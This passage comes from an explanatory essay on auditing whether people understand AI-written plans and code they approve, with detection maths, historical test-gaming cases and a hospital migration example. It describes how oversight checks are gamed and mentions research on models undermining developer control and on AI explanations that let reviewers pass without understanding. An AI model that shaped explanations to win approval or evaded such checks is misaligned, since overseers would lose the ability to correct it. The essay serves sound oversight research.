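rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues print a table without a formula, but this one reproduces every figure in it.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits in three months would almost certainly find at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider that a modest number of audits. Where failures are rarer, they would have auditors look for warning signs instead of picking contributions at random.

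The calculation depends on two stated assumptions, that auditors choose at random and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. It also needs an unstated third, that teams always fail the audit when they don't understand their work, meaning the false-pass rate is zero.

#### When some teams pass without understanding

Let *s* be the share of real failures that an audit exposes. Each audit then finds a failure with probability *sp* instead of *p*, and the formula becomes

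*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *sp*).

If gaming hides half the failures, *s* is 0.5 and the numbers roughly double.

| Share of contributions that should fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 91 | 182 |
| 10% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 25% | 6 | 18 | 35 |

At a 25 percent failure rate, auditors now need 35 audits instead of 17. By the paper's estimates for a pilot, each audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time, so the extra 18 would take roughly 800 hours. If gaming hid nine failures in ten, they would need 182 audits.

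The original 17 audits would still have about a 90 percent chance of finding a failure, but the bigger problem is interpreting a clean result. With a perfect test, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of 17 passes in a row if more than about 24 percent of contributions deserved to fail. If the test misses half the failures, that threshold rises to about 47 percent, so 17 passes could occur even if nobody at the company understands nearly half of its research.

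Even these figures are right only if the hidden failures are spread evenly across the company's units. Suppose half the units have learned to pass any audit and the other half haven't. More audits will find more failures in the second half but none in the first, and the company will spend its time correcting the units that didn't game the audit.

### How well the defences would hold up

Bodkin and colleagues discuss cheating under the name "unrepresentative passing". They expect that giving short notice and withholding the agenda from the team will make cramming difficult. They forbid AI-generated answers and let auditors fail a team they suspect of cheating. They also hope that protecting individuals from punishment will remove much of the motive to cheat.

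#### Late study and earlier understanding

Short notice should work well to stop people from cramming a whole contribution, since nobody can absorb hundreds of code changes in a few days, but it is less effective at stopping them from preparing for the likely questions. In Case A, the lead could have asked an AI tool the night before to list unusual situations and how the program handles each one, and runs that stop early would probably have been near the top of that list.

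Under the proposal, auditors therefore judge what people understood when they approved the work. A good answer at the meeting isn't enough to show that, so auditors also look at records from the time, such as design notes, code comments and transcripts of conversations with AI agents. If records they would expect don't exist, auditors count that against the team.

In the hospital example, an auditor on Thursday would want to know what the reviewer did on Monday. If she had asked the AI system that morning why step 31 comes before the tests, the transcript would be good evidence that she understood the order of the steps. If the system's log showed that she approved all 40 steps within 20 seconds of opening the plan, her excellent answers on Thursday would be weak evidence that she understood it when she approved it.

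The test is especially useful when a contribution has a flaw. A well-prepared lead in Case A might explain that unfinished runs get median scores, a known weakness. The auditor could then ask where the team had recorded it. If the team hadn't, the lead either learned about the weakness later or knew about it and let the program keep supplying other teams.

But records are limited evidence of understanding, because an AI agent can write a design rationale alongside the code and the team can file it without reading it. The document would have the right date and content but would show only that an explanation existed. Transcripts in which people question or correct the agent are better evidence, though less so once people start asking questions just to have them in the transcript.

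Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone never understood a contribution when they have only forgotten it. A person who understood the details in June may not remember them by September. Letting people consult their code during the meeting helps, but auditors will sometimes have to guess whether someone forgot or never understood.

#### Choosing who attends

The organisation under audit proposes the attendees, so it can send its best explainers. Bodkin and colleagues reply that auditors will compare the list with the history of the work. The auditors can then require anyone with a material role to attend and disregard anyone who had no role.

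These rules should keep out a hired expert, but they don't prevent a team from relying on one well-informed member, which the group standard allows. Suppose four people attend and each has a 60 percent chance of being able to answer any given question. If their knowledge is unrelated, at least one can answer 97 percent of the time. Colleagues tend to know and miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but the group will still look much better than its members.

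Bodkin and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that no one person can know every part of a large research project. That's true, and a team can manage well if the person who understands a component is available when it breaks. But a team can pass even if the person who approved a particular step didn't understand it. A hospital that needs to know whether it can trust one reviewer with plans would have to question her alone.

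#### Known rubrics

The paper includes its grading guide. To pass on software, for instance, a team must explain unusual cases and ways the program can fail, describe how the program differs from what the team asked for, and identify dependencies. A manager could turn this guide into a briefing sheet for every project and have an AI system fill it in, much as teachers have taught to examiners' marking guides.

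People need to know what the company expects of them, so secrecy wouldn't be a good solution. Instead, the proposal depends on auditors asking about details that a general briefing leaves out and departing from their agenda when an answer sounds shallow. Auditors also rotate between teams, so that a team can't get used to one person's habits. Auditors need to know the work well to do all this. An auditor who has relied on an AI summary will tend to ask questions based on it, and a team with the same AI tools can predict those. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to use AI to prepare, but require them to understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves, and ask the review board to watch for auditors who rely on AI too much.

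#### Protection from punishment

A failed audit should not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. This removes the kind of pressure on individuals that led missile officers and auditors to share answers. It also makes it easier for researchers to say "I don't know", which is one of the most useful answers in an audit.

The unit still has a lot to lose. A failure can delay a release that hundreds of people are waiting for, and the contributors' managers receive a report on what the team couldn't explain. A company can sincerely promise not to punish anyone, but people will remember who took part in a failed audit. Managers who want to avoid a pause also have a reason to organise rehearsals, even if no individual contributor does.

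Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully, and they expect audits to have a similar effect. If nothing happens to people who fail, though, they may feel less accountable. Perhaps the prospect of being embarrassed in front of knowledgeable strangers is enough, but nobody has tested this on AI researchers.

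#### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who reports a failure may delay a client's product. Bodkin and colleagues accept that outside auditors could go easy on a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Few organisations have the expertise to do the audits, and those that do have only a handful of possible clients. The strongest remedy in the paper is a law requiring outside audits, with someone other than the company choosing the auditor. Without such a law, they propose relying on conflict-of-interest rules and the review board.

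Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this, saying that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an auditor who works inside a company will always need its permission to see things, unless the law grants access.

Comprehension audits would also run into limits on what can be published, because most of their evidence would consist of people describing unreleased work. The independent evaluator METR had this difficulty when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back confidential information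 that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

### Regular checks without AI

Comprehension audits build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues for periodic checks in which people reason without AI help. Under this proposal, organisations would write down what the person in each role must understand, how to test it without assistance, and what signs would show that it has been lost. A software developer might be asked to find a planted bug or trace the causes of a past failure, and a doctor might be asked to review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors.

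| | Lin and colleagues | Bodkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the check is about | A person's ability to oversee a kind of work | A team's understanding of one contribution |
| When the understanding must exist | Now, and at each later check | When the team approved the work |
| What happens after a poor result | Practice, closer involvement in the work, or a change of role | A pause until the team closes the gap |

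Cramming is much less of a problem for Lin and colleagues than for Bodkin and colleagues, for whom a week's study spoils the evidence. If a developer practises finding bugs for a week before Lin and colleagues' check, she will probably be better at finding bugs afterwards, which is what the organisation wants. But she could find every planted bug and still have approved last month's experiment without reading it, and a periodic check wouldn't detect that.

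Both groups want to avoid blaming people for problems they can't control. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that if a job gives someone no realistic chance to understand what they approve, the organisation should redesign the job or move the responsibility to whoever designed it. An audit might find the same problem, but it would begin by recording that the team had failed.

Lin and colleagues ask for regular checks that are not too burdensome, but leave most of the practical details open, including how often to hold the checks and what score is good enough. Bodkin and colleagues criticise the earlier proposal mainly for lacking an auditing process with binding consequences, and their own proposal includes one. An organisation could use both, with regular checks to decide who may approve AI work and occasional audits to find out whether those people are reading it.

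### The pilot

Nobody has yet carried out a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading guide as immature. They propose a three-month pilot in which two outside auditors would conduct at least 22 audits, about two a week. Not counting setup, the pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Failing an audit wouldn't lead to a binding pause.

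They chose 22 audits because that gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if 10 percent of contributions would fail. If gaming hid half of those failures, the chance would drop to about 68 percent. Getting back to 90 percent would take 45 audits, or nearly six months at the same pace. But teams may have less reason to game a pilot than a real audit, because they can't lose a release over a pilot.

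The pilot would mainly test whether the process is workable. For example, two auditors who hear the same answers should agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings, and at least 90 percent of meetings should take place on time. The auditors would also count minor gaps in understanding, since outright failures may be rare.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found almost no problems, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect that they didn't. To help distinguish the two, the company could ask a few engineers who had no part in a contribution to study it for the length of the notice period, with any AI tools they like, and then sit an audit as if the work were theirs. The auditors shouldn't know which teams are genuine. The share of impostors who pass would give a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, just as testing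 students who haven't seen the passage shows how well a reading test works. The impostors would probably have to do some acting, and the company would have to hide the real authors' names in the records.

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have announced a pilot of this kind, but some have begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations to examine how its models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them.

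According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Neither published plan includes testing what OpenAI's researchers understand of their own work.

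The access may also be too narrow for comprehension audits, which require auditors to follow a team's work for months and call in the people responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

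## How checks on reviewers of AI plans would lose value over time

The table compares the seven cases. The last two rows mostly describe designs, because those checks have no track record yet.

| Case | What people could predict | Who gained from a pass or high score | What they rehearsed or shared | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tests | Question writers' habits and themes that ran through a set of questions | College applicants | Nothing, since they could work out answers on the spot | Students without the passages beat chance | A new SAT, which had the same problem |
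| School accountability tests | Topics and styles that came back every year | Schools and teachers | Tested topics and shortcuts | Scores rose much faster than knowledge | Researchers tried out audit items |
| Pilot and reactor operator licensing | Questions in open banks | Candidates and their employers | Published answers | Student pilots did much worse on new questions | The FAA stopped publishing questions, and the NRC requires some new ones |
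| Missile launch officers | Answers that colleagues already had | Officers seeking promotion | Answers sent by phone | Dozens of officers were involved | Pass-fail tests |
| Audit firms | The same test for everyone | Auditors, and firms that needed training records | Answer keys | Hundreds of people cheated | Warnings, monitoring and ethics training |
| Quizzes on AI-written code | In one tool, questions that stay the same on every attempt | Developers with code to merge | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing yet |
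| Comprehension audits | A published grading guide | Teams waiting for a release | Nothing yet | No audits yet | Nothing yet |

In the five cases with a track record, some part of the test stayed the same from one person or one year to the next, and people wanted a good result for reasons that had little to do with the subject. The problem was usually discovered through other tests, whistleblowers or luck, and rarely from the scores themselves.

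Not all of the cases involved dishonesty. Pilots who memorised published answers broke no rule, and neither did most of the teachers. Not everyone who took a shortcut lacked the knowledge, since most missile officers could apparently have passed without help. The cases also provide little evidence about harm, because investigators mostly counted cheats and compared scores instead of looking for mistakes at work. People studied most of these tests because they suspected something was wrong, so the cases can show how a check loses its value but not how often.

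### From a new check to a routine one

Suppose the hospital starts using a five-question check for everyone who approves an AI system's plans. In the first few weeks, some reviewers will pass without understanding a plan, by using cues in the answer options or what they already know about databases. The reading experiments support this claim well. But reviewers don't yet know what kinds of questions to expect, so they can't rehearse for them. A pass is therefore probably better evidence of understanding in those weeks than it will be later, unless the question writers improve faster than the reviewers.

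After a few months, reviewers know to expect one question about backups, one about steps that nobody can undo, and one about whom to call if something fails. They start reading plans for those details and skimming the rest. The school and pilot cases strongly support this step too. How quickly it would happen is conjecture. A teacher sees one state test a year, while a reviewer who checks five plans a day sees 500 questions in 20 working days, so reviewers could learn the pattern in weeks instead of years.

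Reviewers would probably turn next to summaries and answer sheets, since pilots, missile officers and auditors all used prepared answers. There is some evidence that people who supervise AI agents already rely on summaries. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, and one had the agent draw diagrams of large changes to make them easier to review. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

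*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, also suggests this. Almost half of those interviewed described partial or no understanding of what their AI agents did. In its survey, 74 percent reviewed an agent's changes themselves, and 39 percent used another tool or agent to check them. Neither study involved a comprehension check, so the idea that reviewers would prepare summaries to pass one is still conjecture.

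One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, however, read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because his colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked. Expecting questions can therefore make people read more carefully, at least when the questions come from colleagues who need the answers.

In the last stage, managers choose checks that don't delay approvals. If one department's check fails a third of its reviewers and another's fails a tenth, a manager with a deadline will prefer the second, and may believe that its reviewers are better. The cases support only part of this stage. KPMG's Dutch firm monitored little beyond whether people had completed their tests, and PR Quiz lets a team allow unlimited attempts. But none of the cases shows managers comparing checks and choosing the most lenient.

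There are reasons to expect checks on reviewers to lose value over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Bodkin and colleagues list competitive pressure among the objections to their own proposal, since AI companies could gradually weaken the audits to stay ahead of one another. They also found that review becomes less common where volume is highest. In their open-source data, accounts that submitted code changes in bulk got a human review on fewer than 30 percent of them in 2026, down from about half in early 2024. The drop was smaller, to about 40 percent, among projects that were active throughout.

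A check doesn't have to go through all these stages. Companies that run nuclear plants want their candidates to pass, but they can't loosen the licensing exam without the NRC, which has to approve the exam. A hospital that writes, runs and marks its own check can loosen it without outside approval.

### Why the pass rate would look better

Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers understand the plans they approve, and 95 percent of those 60, or 57, pass the check. How many more reviewers pass depends on the false-pass rate among the other 40.

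| False-pass rate | Pass and understand | Pass without understanding | Total passes | Share of passes with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 | 8 | 65 | 88% |
| 50% | 57 | 20 | 77 | 74% |
| 80% | 57 | 32 | 89 | 64% |

In general, if a share *u* of reviewers understand, a share *t* of those pass, and the false-pass rate is *f*, the share of passes with understanding is

*ut* / (*ut* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

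These inputs are invented, but they show how passing can become weaker evidence of understanding while the pass rate rises. If the hospital picked a reviewer at random without any check, she would have a 60 percent chance of understanding her plans. At a false-pass rate of 80 percent, a pass raises that chance only to 64 percent. The check used to stop 32 of the 40 reviewers who didn't understand their plans, and now it stops eight.

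A rise in the pass rate from 65 to 89 percent could also mean that more reviewers understood their plans. If the false-pass rate had stayed at 20 percent, 89 passes would mean that about 92 of the 100 reviewers now did. The hospital sees only the pass rate, so it can't tell whether the number who understood is 92 or 60.

The number of reviewers who understand their plans could be lower than 60. Suppose reviewers read less carefully once they know how to pass, and only 40 of the 100 still understand their plans. With a false-pass rate of 80 percent, 38 of those 40 pass, and so do 48 of the other 60. The pass rate is 86 percent, well above where it started, but most of those who pass don't understand what they are approving.

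### When the AI that wrote the plan also explains it

In the older cases, the people who supplied the answers hadn't produced the thing under review. An AI system can write a plan, explain it, and write the questions about it. Suppose it explains that step 31 of the hospital's plan deletes the old records to prevent duplicates. When the reviewer is asked why step 31 does this, she answers "to prevent duplicates" and gets the mark, but she still hasn't noticed that the deletion comes before the tests. If the AI system has overlooked this too, neither its explanation nor its answer key will help her find the mistake.

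A check could lose value without any attempt to deceive the reviewer, because a helpful explanation of a plan will answer the obvious questions about it. This may also become hard to avoid. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

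#### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers ran into a similar problem when they tried to measure whether explanations help people understand AI models. In a simulatability test, an observer tries to predict a model's answer, with and without an explanation. If the explanation improves the predictions, it may have taught the observer something about the model, or it may only have given away the answer.

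In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues called this leakage. They counted an explanation as leaking if an observer, usually a language model standing in for a person, could predict the answer from the explanation alone. In one example, the question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and one option was exhaustion. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can pick exhaustion from the options without seeing the question.

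By this measure, about 85 percent of the human-written explanations for one set of questions leaked, as did about 97 percent for another. Hase and colleagues therefore didn't treat leakage as a fault. They calculated how much explanations improved the observer's predictions, separately for those that leaked and those that didn't, then averaged the two results. With one model's explanations, the observer predicted 94 percent of answers correctly, but this average was about minus 16 percentage points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead.

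Crowd workers also rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. If reviewers have similar tastes, they will prefer the explanations that make a check easiest to pass.

Later work found that hiding the answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers to predict how another model would sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. On several datasets the observers got more than 70 percent right without any explanation or examples, much as students could answer SAT questions without the passages. Researchers can prevent this by replacing the professions with labels such as "Class_0". But Poché and colleagues also tested an "explanation" that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It beat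 every other method they compared in that setting, although it contained no information about how the model made its decisions.

#### Do explanations also help?

AI explanations can contain real information, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would say about a similar case, for example a patient of a different age. This is a harder test to pass by leakage, because the explanation concerns the first case and the prediction concerns the second. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

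(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent, that would be a quarter of the possible gain. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11 and 37 percent of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. That is a good reason to let the AI system that wrote a plan explain it.

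Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reviewer who had learned the stated principle could have explained the first choice and still mispredicted the second.

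The observers in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 percent. Language models doing the same kind of task improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

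The study was small and used an old model, and a second look at the questions might have raised people's confidence anyway. Other results on confidence are mixed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that when AI-written explanations accompanied charts about a model's decisions, people trusted the model more and felt they understood it better. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't change people's confidence in decisions they made with an AI system's advice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that making explanations more fluent didn't necessarily make a model's behaviour easier to predict, though its observer was again a language model.

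A check on AI plans is most dangerous when its questions ask for things the explanation already contains. The reviewer may then feel well informed and pass, and she and the hospital will take the pass as confirmation that she understands the plan. A company could accidentally make this worse by training its AI system to get plans approved quickly, since that would reward explanations that help people pass. This effect of training is conjecture, but training in the opposite direction seems difficult. When Hase and colleagues trained one model to avoid leaking answers in its explanations, the share of explanations that leaked fell only from 86 to 75 percent.

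### Can reviewers memorise answers about a new plan?

One objection is that pilots and auditors could memorise answers because they faced the same questions as their peers. Every AI plan is new, so a reviewer can't learn in advance what a particular step does.

The objection is right that nobody can give a reviewer the exact answers in advance, unless several people review the same plan or she can retake the check. New details also help, as they did when researchers changed the data in the pilots' calculations.

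But a check can repeat the same types of question about different plans. Suppose a reviewer often has to name the riskiest step and say what she would look at first if the plan failed halfway. She can name the step that changes live data, because it is hard to reverse, and say she would first look at the logs and the latest backup. Those answers would suit the hospital's database move, a payroll update or a new booking website. Like the 3:4:5 ratio that pupils learned for triangles, they work on cases she has never seen.

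A reviewer would find it much harder to prepare for a question about what happens to an appointment that a clinic books during the copying, because she has to think about this particular plan. But an AI tool could still answer the question for her, so asking about new plans protects a check only against memorised answers.

### Testing the EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act probably wouldn't cover the hospital's database move, but it might cover an AI system that helped diagnose the hospital's patients. Under Article 14, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

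The article requires that people be able to understand the system but doesn't mention a test of whether they do. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways an inspector might check, and expect real tests to fall somewhere between them.

The cheaper way to inspect oversight is with a checklist. An inspector would confirm that the overseer has been adequately trained and warned against trusting AI output too much, and that there is a stop button. Langer and colleagues point out that a company could pass such a checklist without its oversight being effective. They add that until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best available.

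The alternative is to measure performance. Overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and overrode wrong outputs. This comes much closer to testing understanding, but it takes time and expertise, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff.

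Companies have more reason to game a performance test, because they could fail it. They could send their best people, or train everyone to spot the kinds of error in the last test. If the score counted only the errors people caught, an overseer could get full marks by rejecting everything. With 10 wrong outputs among 100, she would catch all 10 but also reject 90 good ones, so the test would also have to count wrongly rejected outputs.

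A checklist is still easier to pass without understanding than a performance test. A company can truthfully record that an overseer completed her training even if she learned nothing from it. The audit firms' training records had this weakness even before anyone shared answers. Gaming a performance test takes some effort, and an overseer who practises finding last year's errors at least learns to find some errors.

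Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by using a performance test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but a company with excellent paperwork would always get a clear result. Inspectors would then measure performance mainly at companies with poor paperwork, and might never test the overseers at a company that had learned exactly what the checklist required.

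## Designing questions that rehearsed answers do not satisfy

A check should stay useful longer if reviewers have to work out the answers from the plan in front of them. Suppose the hospital's AI system now proposes to move the doctors' medication-ordering database to new servers over a weekend. The shortened plan has seven steps.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday 20:00 | The system starts copying the database to the new servers and keeps adding new orders to the copy |
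| 2 | Saturday 22:00 | The old servers stop taking orders, and doctors write orders on paper |
| 3 | Saturday 22:10 | A technician opens the records of ten made-up test patients on the new servers |
| 4 | Saturday 22:20 | The wards connect to the new servers, and doctors order on screen again |
| 5 | Saturday 22:30 | The system stops copying |
| 6 | Saturday 23:00 | Staff start typing the paper orders into the new database |
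| 7 | Sunday 18:00 | A technician wipes the old servers |

### Questions that a summary answers

The reviewer also gets a summary. According to the summary, the system copies the database continuously, doctors use paper during a short pause on Saturday night, a technician tests the new servers before the wards connect, and the hospital wipes the old servers on Sunday. She could answer all the weak questions below from this summary alone.

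| Weak question | Answer from the summary | Stronger question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the copy stay up to date? | The system copies new orders continuously | Which step fails first if the copy lags by 40 minutes? | Step 4, because the wards would see orders only up to 21:40 |
| Why do doctors write orders on paper? | So they can still order during the pause | A doctor cancels a drug on paper at 22:05. What does a nurse see on screen at 22:30? | The drug, because nobody enters the cancellation before 23:00 |
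| Which step is hardest to undo? | Wiping the old servers | Until when could the hospital go back to the old servers without losing any orders? | 22:20, because later orders exist only on the new servers |

To answer the question about the lag, the reviewer has to find the moment when the wards start to depend on the copy. She also has to see that the test at 22:10 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test patients' records don't change.

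To answer the question about the cancelled drug, the reviewer has to follow a single order through the plan. If she answers correctly, she will see that a nurse could give a patient a drug that a doctor has cancelled, for at least 40 minutes after the screens come back, which is a reason not to approve the plan.

The summary suggests the wrong answer to the question about going back. Someone who has learned to name the irreversible step will say Sunday at 18:00, which is almost 20 hours too late.

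These questions all change the circumstances or trace a consequence. The hospital could also plant errors in the plan, ask follow-up questions, or have an outsider draw questions at random.

| Design | Makes it harder to pass by | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed circumstances | Repeating a summary or a remembered answer | Coaching in the usual kinds of change | Someone has to work out the right answers |
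| Planted errors | Paraphrasing the plan | Learning the usual kinds of error | Two versions of the plan, and safeguards so that nobody carries out the wrong one |
| Follow-up questions | Reciting a rehearsed answer | Picking up hints from the examiner | An examiner's time, or an AI examiner that someone has to test |
| Random questions from outside | Coaching by a manager or answers from colleagues | Test-wiseness and general knowledge of databases | An outsider has to learn the plan |

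All four designs need a supervised room or a computer that blocks other software, because none of them stops a reviewer from asking an AI tool for the answers.

### Changing the circumstances

An examiner can produce many versions of the question about the lag by changing the number. If the copy is *L* minutes behind, the wards connect with the last *L* − 20 minutes of orders missing, because copying continues for 20 minutes after the old servers stop taking orders. When copying stops at 22:30, the last *L* − 30 minutes of orders never reach the new servers. (If either figure is negative, nothing is missing.)

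| Lag | Orders missing when the wards connect | Orders that never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | None |
| 25 minutes | Last 5 minutes | None |
| 40 minutes | Last 20 minutes | Last 10 minutes |

Testing specialists call this item cloning, which means making several questions from one template. Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan studied it in *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* (2002) as a way to supply the many questions needed for exams that people can take on any day. The best clones change the correct answer as well as the number in the question. A reviewer who has heard from a colleague that the answer is "step 4" will be right about a 40-minute lag but wrong about a 10-minute lag, which causes no failure.

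Changing a question slightly still leaves an advantage to people who have seen another version. In *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, 2004), 406 college students took two mathematics tests, and some questions on the second were close variants of questions on the first. Students at every level of ability did better on questions when they had already seen a close variant. Some had read worked solutions between the tests, so part of the gain may have been real learning.

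Some students had also seen questions that looked like those on the second test but needed different mathematics, and this reduced the benefit. Koretz and Béguin note that these lookalikes were generally harder than the other variants, and suggest that people may focus on a question's style at the expense of its content. An examiner could use lookalikes to catch reviewers who answer from memory, but might also catch a tired reviewer who understands the plan and reads the question too quickly.

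The closest evidence from a professional exam is the study of student pilots, who did worse on charts and calculations when researchers changed the data. Nobody seems to have tested people who review AI plans with questions that change the circumstances.

### Planting an error

A planted-error test is closer to a reviewer's real job, because nobody tells her where to look. Suppose the hospital corrects the flaw in the plan by having staff enter the paper orders before the wards reconnect. It then prepares a second version, identical except that copying stops at 21:55 on Saturday, five minutes before the old servers stop taking orders. Some reviewers get the sound version and others get the flawed one.

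*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes this method of pairing a sound case with one containing a single wrong fact. Lavinda developed it to test chatbots on chemistry results, but it suits people too. The sound version shows how often reviewers raise false alarms. If 70 percent reject the flawed plan and 60 percent reject the sound one, most of the rejections come from general suspicion.

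Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong and how to fix it. In one of Lavinda's trials, ChatGPT recognised that a quantity had the wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake. Asking for reasons helps protect the hospital from its own errors too, because a reviewer who rejects the version meant to be sound may have found a problem that the testers missed.

Some regulators already test people this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. The paper proposes similar tests for AI companies to measure how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun testing their monitors, but apparently none has published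 a comparable test of its reviewers.

The paper also proposes planting bad recommendations in decisions that companies reserve for people and counting how many those people override. It cites a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86 percent of the time.

#### How often do people find planted errors?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants found and fixed only 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round, although the researchers had warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round.

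Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. When they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Time was a better guide, as they spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 6 on those where they missed it. A hospital will therefore learn more about whether reviewers understand a plan by planting an error in it than by asking them whether they feel they understand it.

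The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret, because participants may have become better at checking code or may only have learned to expect hidden defects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so such tests probably overstate how many real problems reviewers would catch.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results suggest that planting an error every few months won't keep reviewers alert the rest of the time.

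Mixing unlabeled flawed plans in with real ones partly deals with the problem of suspicion, because a reviewer who suspects that any plan could be a test has a reason to read them all carefully. The hospital must make sure that an approved test plan can't run, and reviewers may resent the deception if nobody has told them that such tests happen.

A reviewer could also ask an AI tool to find the planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had removed information from a paper. An examiner might therefore delete a step from the plan instead of altering one. That could also make the test harder for people, but Litvak didn't test people.

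### Follow-up questions and AI examiners

Suppose an examiner asks what the hospital would do if the new servers failed at 23:30 on Saturday, and the reviewer says it would go back to the old ones. That answer would suit almost any plan. The examiner then asks which orders would be missing from the old servers. If the reviewer says none, because the system keeps both databases up to date, she has misunderstood the plan. Copying runs in only one direction and stops at 22:30, so the old servers would have no orders from after 22:00.

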